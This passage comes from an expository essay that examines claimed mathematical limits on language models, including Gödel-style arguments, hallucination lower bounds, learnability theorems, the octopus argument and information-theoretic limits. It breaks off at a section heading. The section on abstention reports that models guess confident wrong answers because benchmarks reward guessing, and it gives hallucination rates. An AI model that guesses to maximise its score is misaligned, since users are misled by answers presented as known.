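The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true. $F$ can prove that too. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician would have to know that $F$ is consistent, and nobody could expect to see this about a system complicated enough to describe a human mind. Mathematicians also sometimes contradict themselves, so the system that describes them may be inconsistent. C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can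 consistently assert it, but that doesn't prove that everyone else has a mental power Lucas lacks.

Penrose's conclusion also requires a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate. Aaronson wrote in *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!* that he sees no evidence that any mechanism, inside or outside a brain, can reliably solve an uncomputable problem.

Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, uses Gödel's method to argue that every sufficiently expressive finite system, including language models and legal systems, has a theorem it cannot produce unaided. Buono assumes that a program can always decide whether a statement is derivable, because it can list all the derivations. But the list is endless, so searching it can only confirm that a derivation exists. If there is none, the search never stops.

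Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, but that the theorems leave open how much intelligence it can show if it is not expected to be infallible.

### Infinitely many errors at a negligible rate

A proof that a model makes infinitely many errors does not establish how often it makes them, because the questions it gets wrong may be ones that people almost never ask. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first thirty questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, yet errs less than once in a billion questions. Such a proof therefore does not support Mohsin and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Their own version guarantees only one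 error per model, because it sets question $k$ against model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always model $k$.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that there is a set of correct answers on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They also give a training procedure that, with enough accurate examples, makes the probability of an error as small as anyone likes. This holds for any set of correct answers, including that one, and however often people ask each question.

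Their procedure memorises the answers to all short questions and ignores the rest. This is impractical, because the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than $10^{28}$ strings of twenty characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, without assumptions about language, no method can do much better in the worst case. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish that any real training set is large enough, but it does show that diagonalisation doesn't imply errors that users would notice. When models make such errors, the cause must lie in the data or the training method, and developers can improve both.

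*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable in an open world, where a system meets situations unlike those it has learned from. That is a more realistic reason to expect mistakes, but people make mistakes for the same reason.

The theorem in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) concerns a model's confidence rather than the truth of its answers. A transformer adds up contributions from many internal components before it turns the total into probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two components each give the same one 80%. Adding their scores raises that to 94%. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, a model cannot avoid this extra confidence while also truthfully representing the information in its components, using all the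 relevant components and giving the best available answer.

Extra confidence is often justified, though. If two answers are equally likely at first, and two independent witnesses who are each right 80% of the time choose the same one, Bayes' rule gives that answer about a 94% chance of being right. Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorem does not prove any output false.

### Facts that appear once

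*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a rate of error for arbitrary facts, which the results above do not. Arbitrary facts are those that no pattern in the data reveals, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday.

Their theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it gives a certain probability occur in real text, on average, with that probability.

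Suppose the training text contains 10,000 accurate statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them give a birthday that appears only once. The other 8,000 repeat the birthdays of better-known people, of whom there may be only a few hundred. If we hide one of the 10,000 statements at random, the chance that the remaining 9,999 don't mention that person's birthday is 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%. The next birthday statement from the same source should have about the same chance of being about somebody new. Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

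About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore give birthdays that were not in its training data. The model can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false. The model could avoid these errors by repeating only birthdays from its training data. But those would then make up 100% of its birthday statements, compared with about 80% of the ones in real text, so the model would no longer be calibrated.

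The formal result is that, with 99% probability over the choice of training data,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\; M-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $M$ is the share of training statements that appear only once, $|F|$ is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, $|H|$ is the number of plausible false ones and $n$ is the number of training statements. The theorem assumes that the training text is accurate, that its statements are independent draws from one source, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

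For birthdays, $|F|/|H|$ is 1/364, so the third term is 0.82 and the bound is useless. The bound is useful for facts that have far more false versions, such as who ate what, where, when and why. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions also becomes vacuous once the training set is too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version that does cover birthdays. It replaces the 0.82 with 2/364, or about 0.005, but it subtracts a larger correction for the size of the sample,

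$$\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}.$$

For 10,000 statements the correction is 0.90, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate in the example above, and the 20% remains an estimate. For ten million statements with the same share of single mentions, the correction is 0.04, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 15% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that would be wrong at most 20.4% of the time, so the guaranteed minimum could not be much higher.

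The argument covers less than the first paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that the training text repeats, or on facts that follow a rule, such as arithmetic. Published books and articles are usually mentioned several times in the training text, so the theorem does not explain invented references, which were among the most notorious early hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have been too small to store so many details.

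The theorem doesn't depend on how the model works. It would apply equally to a person who had to state birthdays in the same proportions as a newspaper does. But people don't have to, because they can keep quiet about birthdays they don't know.

### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to errors of every kind by comparing writing with an easier task. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. A judge receives a statement that comes half of the time from real text and half of the time from $E$, chosen at random, and must say whether it is valid. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. If the judge is wrong with probability $m$, then the model's own rate of error when it writes is at least

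$$2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof is short. Each kind of statement comes up half the time, so $2m$ is the share of $E$ that the judge accepts plus the share of real text it rejects.

1. The model gives every error it accepts a probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore writes these errors at least as often as their share of $E$.
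2. The share of real text that the judge rejects is at most $\delta$ more than the total probability that the model gives to rejected statements. Some of that probability belongs to errors. The rest belongs to valid statements with at most $1/|E|$ each, which add up to at most $|V|/|E|$.

Adding the two parts gives the inequality. If nothing in the training data separates true birthdays from false ones, the judge can only guess, so $m$ is close to one half and the model is wrong almost every time it writes such a birthday. Ordinary pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could fit the text better just by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements it accepts.

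The inequality also covers errors caused by a poor method rather than a missing fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its reasoning and correctly counted one, so no theorem made the mistake inevitable for later models.

### The option of saying "I don't know"

The lower bounds apply most directly to base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, using a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system imitates human text poorly, so it is not calibrated, and the bounds do not require it to make errors. Further training can make a language model more like this system. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that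 accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some indication of when it is likely to be wrong, and base models often have one. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it less closely afterwards.

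Models still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They blame the way developers test models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Giving the model a search engine does not change this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

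They propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% confident should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is $0.6-3\times0.4=-0.6$. At 80% confidence, the expected score is $0.8-3\times0.2=0.2$, so the model should answer.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and again argues that tests of accuracy reward unwarranted guessing. The arithmetic behind this is beyond dispute, but only experiments with different scoring can settle how much of the guessing in real models comes from this incentive.

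### Producing valid sentences without knowing the language

A model can also avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of outputs that are certain to be valid. The theory behind this goes back to 1967, when E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees only correct examples. An opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning any set of strings, from a list that the learner knows. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one by one, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a language. It succeeds if at some point it names the right one and never changes its answer after that.

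Gold proved that for many lists no learner, human or machine, can always succeed. For example, let $L_0$ contain the whole numbers from 0 upwards, $L_1$ those from −1 upwards, $L_2$ those from −2 upwards, and so on, and let $L_\infty$ contain all whole numbers. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and continues upwards until the learner names $L_0$, which it must eventually do because $L_0$ may be the language. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner names $L_1$, then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner names each language in turn, the opponent ends up revealing every whole number, so the language was $L_\infty$ and the learner has changed its answer infinitely often.

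In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan set an easier goal. Their learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language, not name it. They proved that for any list of infinite languages, some learner eventually stops making errors. In the example, the learner can always give a number larger than any it has seen, which is valid and new whichever language the opponent chose.

This learner never produces a negative number it has not already seen. If the lowest number so far is −7, −8 may or may not be valid. A learner that outputs −8 risks an error, but one that never takes such risks leaves out infinitely many valid numbers if the language is $L_\infty$. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas studied the general conflict between breadth and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues summarise the research as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that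 generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range.

The difficulty arises because the learner sees only correct examples. If the opponent also revealed that −8 is invalid, only the eight languages from $L_0$ to $L_7$ would remain, and the learner could settle on the right one after finitely many examples. Language models now get this kind of information in training, when a person or a proof checker rejects their answers.

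### Hallucination rates in 2026

Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. Live in the Future reports hallucination rates for three of them on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rate for GPT-5.5 is 86%, although it answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the figures cannot be shares of all questions. They must be shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

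| Model | Gave a wrong answer | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 64% |

On this reading, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined to answer only 6%. Most questions people ask are probably easier than these, so the figures do not estimate how often the models are wrong in ordinary use, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the gap between 86% and 36% suggests that how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer depends heavily on how its developers train it. A model could score 0% by declining every question, so a low rate is an achievement only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

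## The claimed proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

None of the theorems discussed so far rules out a language model with all the abilities of a person. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly produce such a system by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. Unlike Penrose, they accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they claim that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

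### The engineer's problem

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data come from a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ that represents human behaviour. Each draw gives a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, and something a person might do in it, written as a string of $m$ bits. Out of the set $B$ of all possible behaviours, only those in a smaller set $B_s$ count as human-like in situation $s$. Dr. Ingenia must find a program $A$, at most $K$ bits long, such that

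$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal D}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. If 1,000 out of a million behaviours are human-like in every situation, that rate is 0.1%, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat it by a small margin, $\varepsilon(n)$. This margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. The method may also fail most of the time, provided that its chance of finding a good enough program also shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$.

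Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set low requirements for this task, which they call AI-by-Learning. They reason that the real task is at least as hard, because engineers have worse data and want much more than a slight improvement on chance. If AI-by-Learning is infeasible, then the real task must be too.

### How the proof works

Their main result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof shows that a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would also solve a second problem that computer scientists already knew to be hard. This second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, has no special connection to people. A source produces strings of $n$ bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and one of two cases holds:

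- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most $k$ bits predicts every label correctly.
- **Chance:** no program of at most $k$ bits, however slow, predicts the labels with a probability above $\tfrac12+2^{-n^{1-\delta}}$, where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For $n=100$ and $\delta=\tfrac12$, this is 50.1%.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that the task of telling which case holds is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Enormous sudoku puzzles could then be solved and state-of-the-art encryption broken (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

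Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set $K=k$, and run the method on samples from the source.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best score. If it is clearly above 50%, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".

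In the perfect case a good program exists, so the method will eventually find one that beats guessing, whereas in the chance case no such program exists. The testing is feasible because the margin is not too small. For example, 40,000 fresh samples are enough to tell a success rate of 51% from one of 50%, since the standard error is then a quarter of a percentage point.

Both the procedure and Hirahara's proof use randomness, so the theorem assumes that no fast randomised method can solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This conjecture, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies P ≠ NP and, like it, is widely believed but unproven.

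### What the theorem was supposed to show about current AI

Every existing AI system was produced by a procedure that was feasible to run. Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that none of these systems can have solved the learning problem, and that all of them are at best "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They expect the same of any system built in the next few decades. They also think engineers could not build language, reasoning and perception separately and then combine them, because a feasible way to do that would be a feasible way to build the whole. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest add that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI.

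Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it could not support a prediction of when human-like AI will arrive, because NP-hardness doesn't determine how much computation a problem of any particular size requires. The 2024 paper also warns that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", but this can be true of a system that is wrong in only a tiny fraction of them. A hundred bits can describe about $10^{30}$ situations, so a program that errs on one in a billion of them is wrong in more than $10^{21}$.

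### One letter for two distributions

The more serious problem is that the proof is not about human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal D$ as the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof use it for whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that learns human behaviour may be useless on the labelled strings from that source, in which case step 1 of the procedure fails.

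The paper's appendix requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution", and the proof is valid under that requirement. But such a method would have to learn from every source that an efficient process could generate, and imitating people does not need a method that general. It was well known long before 2024 that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. No step of the proof changes, because none uses a fact about people. The proof would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although a neural network did it successfully in 2012. It would also show that learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale is intractable, although that task is trivial.

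His other comparison is with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists when each condition involves only two variables. So anyone who says that a particular list is hard has to examine that list.

Perfect data and a low bar for success make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to cope with every efficient source makes it harder, so the theorem gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like intelligence can be learned from data, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. A journal version of his criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

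### Two further checks

The success criterion suggests that human behaviour is not one of the hard cases. Programs that ignore the situation and always give the same reply score exactly at chance when averaged over all possible replies, so the best of them beats chance unless every reply is appropriate equally often. In the chance case of Perfect-vs-Chance, by contrast, the two labels are almost equally common, so a constant answer gains almost nothing.

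Human replies are very different. Suppose that replies are 100 bits long and that a billion of them are human-like in each situation. A random reply then succeeds less than once in $10^{21}$ attempts. "I don't know" is a human-like answer to a far larger share of questions, so a program that always gives that answer meets the theorem's standard. Yet van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems "fail to meet the low standard" in their theorem. A stricter standard would exclude this program, but proving that human behaviour is too hard to learn to that standard would still require using facts about how people behave.

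The second check concerns the limit $K$ on the program's length. When a perfect program exists in Hirahara's construction, it computes the parity of some selection of the input bits. A learner can find such a rule quickly by solving linear equations, and can write it down using about one bit for each input bit. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job. Van Rooij and colleagues describe $K$ as the engineer's available memory and note that the engineer can buy more. For inputs of 1,000 bits, little more than 1,000 bits of memory would make these particular sources easy to learn.

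This second problem can be fixed. If secure cryptography exists, there are efficiently computable rules that no efficient method can learn, however large a program it may produce. This version needs a stronger assumption than the original theorem, and it also shows only that some sources are hard to learn.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem is a more extreme result about learning from arbitrary sources. Under the theorem, every learner does exactly as well as guessing at predicting labels for inputs it has not seen, when its performance is averaged over every possible way of labelling them.

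There are eight possible three-bit inputs. Suppose a learner has seen six of them with their labels, and each label matched the first bit of its input. The other two inputs can be labelled in four ways, all compatible with the examples. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both labels right in one of these cases, one right in two and neither in the last, so its average score is 50%.

A learner that prefers short rules will predict that the remaining labels also match the first bit. This preference does not improve predictions on average over the four cases, but it helps greatly if labels in the real world tend to follow short rules. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, and every learning method has one. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, meaning that it looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs well.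 In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij presented the intractability result with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design.

Some people read the no-free-lunch theorem as showing that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson disputed this in 2024. The theorem gives equal weight to all possible functions, and most of these have no structure to learn, as the security company Pentera explains in a post that discusses their paper. For example, a function that assigns a 0 or 1 to every ten-bit input is a table of 1,024 bits, and fewer than one in half a million such tables can be compressed by even twenty bits. Real data are usually much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural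 networks also favour compressible patterns, and they found that even language models with random, untrained weights tend to produce simple sequences. One general preference for simplicity can therefore work for many real problems.

This is a good answer to the pessimistic reading of no free lunch, but it doesn't fully answer van Rooij and colleagues. Their theorem is stronger in one respect, because its sources have structure. In the perfect case, a short and fast program predicts every label. But a pattern that is simple to describe can still be very hard to find. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, also has a short program, yet no known efficient method can learn to predict its output from examples. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players obey the rules of chess, for example), but this doesn't show that it is learnable.

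### Generality and following instructions

Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without discussing Guerzhoy's objection, though a footnote in their article suggests an answer to the ImageNet example. They accept that AI systems may mimic people on clearly bounded tasks but deny that they can do so across all domains. The 2024 paper makes the same distinction, with the example of a person who can play chess, work out why the opponent has left the room angry, and later use the episode in a novel.

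This is a real difference between a person and an image classifier, but the proof does not use it. To use it, van Rooij and colleagues would have to express generality as a mathematical property of $\mathcal D$ and show that sources with this property can be as hard as Perfect-vs-Chance.

A more promising way to repair the proof relies on people's ability to carry out any procedure with pen and paper. If human behaviour includes running every possible program, then it includes running some whose outputs no learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this version works. People may in practice run only known algorithms or close variants of them, and the training data could contain the code. The data could also contain the intermediate steps that people write down, which would make learning easier. If the data omit something essential, the learner will certainly fail, but this is uninteresting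 because a person would fail too. For example, neither a learner nor another person can predict how someone will encrypt a message with a secret random key as long as the message.

Instructions also change the learning problem. When people follow a written procedure, the procedure is part of the situation, so a model can read the program instead of having to guess it from its outputs. The model has to learn one general skill, following instructions. The Llama 4 model that Lewandowski and colleagues used already had a simple version of this skill, since it correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a universal machine.

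### Evolution and childhood

Guerzhoy raises a broader objection to any argument that human-level language is computationally out of reach. Because nature produced people who speak, Guerzhoy thinks anyone making such an argument must either doubt P ≠ NP or believe that something exponentially unlikely happened.

But evolution had to solve the problem at only one size. A search that takes $2^n$ trials is intractable by the usual definition. For $n=100$, it takes about $10^{30}$ trials, which is roughly the number of bacteria alive on Earth. If each bacterium counted as a trial, one generation would be enough to finish the search, whereas a data centre running a trillion trials per second would need 40 billion years. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows how large a search evolution ran or how much of it an engineer could skip.

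The unlikely event is also easier to accept than it sounds, because our existence alone is poor evidence about how likely evolution was to succeed. Anyone who wonders about the origin of language lives on a planet where language evolved. If the universe has enough planets, such people will exist somewhere even if success is extremely rare. Guerzhoy mentions this selection effect but still treats the unlikely event as the harder thing to believe.

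Evolution is not a direct counterexample to the Ingenia Theorem either, because it did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Children do learn from such samples, and nearly all of them come to speak and act like the people around them within a few years, from limited experience. This has happened billions of times, so a selection effect cannot explain it. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computation and let Dr. Ingenia use any method, so she could use whatever method children use.

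Defenders of the proof could reply that children do more than sample behaviour. Children act, receive corrections and have bodies like those of the people they imitate, and their brains have inductive biases that evolution had to find first. But the human genome limits how much evolution can have supplied. It has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. So a compact set of inductive biases, combined with a few years of the right experience, is enough for a physical learner. Engineers may still find it hard to discover equally good biases or to provide equivalent experience.

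### What a proof would have to describe

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and that definition must not single out one fixed distribution. If a program can match a given distribution, then a trivial learner with that program built in can ignore the data and output the program. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that such a program exists for human behaviour.

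The theorem would therefore have to cover a family of possible human behaviours, such as all the languages and cultures that people could have, and show that no efficient method can learn every member. The family must be varied enough that no single set of built-in preferences suits all of it, but every member must still be recognisably human. The sources in Perfect-vs-Chance are varied enough, if the conjecture holds, but nobody has shown that they resemble anything people do. Human languages don't seem varied enough, because a child can learn whichever one it grows up with, so one set of preferences seems to suit them all.

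A proof could instead cover only part of human behaviour, but Guerzhoy says its author would then have to show that this part is interesting in itself. Either way, the definition of the behaviour has to come from cognitive science, which does not yet have one. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that nobody knows how to implement capacities such as reasoning and language computationally, and that every theory of what those capacities compute is still a conjecture.

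## The claim that a model cannot go beyond the text it learned from

Critics give different reasons for thinking that a language model's training text limits what it can do. Some argue that text alone cannot teach a model what words mean. Others argue that a system trained to imitate people can never do better than the people it imitates.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) made the best-known case that text alone cannot teach meaning. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a real window in mind. A model trained only to predict strings receives the words but not the window or the intention, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the words relate to either.

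"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies with praise that B often used. Later, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

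Bender and Koller tested the bear example on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by having it continue a scene in which a man with some sticks asks a survivalist for advice. One continuation told him to punch the bear and run to the store, another to go and get his gun, and a third to place the sticks over his head so that he would feel no fear. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the addition problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

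The prediction about sums failed almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out the same year, learned only by predicting text. In OpenAI's tests, it got every two-digit addition right after seeing a few examples. The writer Gwern Branwen gave it both of Bender and Koller's prompts that summer, and reported correct sums and much more sensible advice about the bear. Today's models handle both prompts easily, but they may have been trained on the article. GPT-3 is a fairer test because OpenAI collected its training text before the article appeared.

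The claim also doesn't cover most of today's models. Bender and Koller allowed that a model could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from data that mark one passage as following from another. Developers now train models on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on problems with checkable answers. So even if a model cannot learn meaning from text prediction alone, that is little evidence that a system such as Claude cannot learn it.

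There is also direct evidence that a model trained only on strings of symbols can learn about what those symbols describe. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to continue games with legal moves almost every time. The researchers could read off which squares held which colour from the network's internal numbers, and when they edited those numbers, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. The model had not learned that Othello is a game people play with discs, but it had learned a good deal about the discs from the move lists.

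### Whether performance was the point

Defenders of the octopus argument reply that correct answers don't prove understanding. If meaning is a relation between words and intentions, a model can give the right sum without grasping what a sum is, as a pocket calculator does. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions perfectly by following rules in a book, and concluded that the man understands neither the questions nor his answers.

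This reply makes the argument impossible for any future model to refute, because a view that allows perfect answers without understanding sets no limit on what a model can do. Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller did predict a limit, arguing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They reasoned that because people constantly have new things to say, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But a learner that has found a general method doesn't need to memorise each case. For example, the addition procedure that children learn at school works for any of the nearly $10^{1000}$ pairs of 500-digit numbers.

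Part of the disagreement is about words. *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael's account of the debate, describes "outright confusion" over what the claim was. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, separates the standing meaning of a sentence from what a particular speaker intends by it. A model could learn a lot about how sentences relate to one another, and so about their standing meaning, without having intentions of its own.

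Christopher Potts and colleagues were more cautious in their part of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They thought it far from obvious that foundation models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason to rule it out. Later progress has not contradicted that position.

### A theorem about learning meaning from form

Bender and Koller considered one objection that led to a theorem. Programmers often write tests into their code, such as a line asserting that `2 + 6` equals `8`. They expect these tests to pass, so a model trained on enough code has some evidence of the values of expressions. Bender and Koller answered that a model could use this evidence only if its developer had equipped it to recognise the tests.

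Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get from such tests at most. Their learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. After finitely many questions, it must give each expression a representation. A second program, which can't ask questions, must then use two expressions' representations to tell whether they have the same value in any context where both can occur.

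If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as `2 + 6` does, the learner can always succeed. It checks all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then represents the expression by that string's position in the order. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when they are equal.

The learner can fail if values depend on context. Suppose a program contains a number $n$ and a function `leq()`, which is true when $n$ is below a secret limit $M$. If $M$ is infinite, `leq()` always equals `True`. A learner that checks this for values of $n$ up to 1,000 would get the same answers if $M$ were 1,001, so it must produce the same representations in both cases. At $n=2{,}000$, however, `leq()` equals `True` only if $M$ is infinite, so the second program must be wrong about one of the cases. Gold's opponent defeated his learner in much the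 same way, by always having another negative number to reveal.

The theorem is correct, but the difficulty does not come from text, because a person who could learn about $M$ only by making such comparisons would face it too. The theorem also requires the learner to be right for every $n$, however large. If $n$ never exceeds a million, the learner can find out all it needs to know about $M$ with twenty questions, by halving the range each time. If it could ask a question after seeing $n$, one would be enough. Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

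### Information and computation

One version of the claim that an imitator cannot surpass its sources is true. If a model reproduces the probabilities of human writing exactly, and people who attempt a certain problem solve it 30% of the time, the model will also solve it 30% of the time. To do better, either the model must depart from perfect imitation or a program must process its output, for example by discarding wrong answers.

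A more ambitious version appeals to information theory. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $T$ the training text and $M$ the trained model. If the model learns about the world only through the text, then

$$I(W;M)\le I(W;T),$$

where $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. This is the data processing inequality, and it holds for any training method. No processing of the text will reveal a stranger's birthday if nothing in the text bears on it.

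The inequality doesn't cover conclusions that follow from the text, because information theory measures uncertainty for an observer with unlimited time to think. For example, 8,633 is the product of the primes 89 and 97. Once such an observer knows the product, learning the factors adds no information. The same is true when the product has thousands of digits, even though no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. Likewise, a theorem adds no information to a textbook that lists the axioms it follows from. So the inequality can't rule out a model that proves theorems no person has proved.

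In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without any human games. It started with only the rules, which fit on a page, and improved by computing their consequences through play against itself. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Predicting a text well can be much harder than writing it, so even under the ordinary training objective, the author's ability is not a natural limit on the model's. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that the internet probably contains lists that give the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever made such a list started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. Nobody expects it to succeed when the primes are large.

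### A chess model better than its teachers

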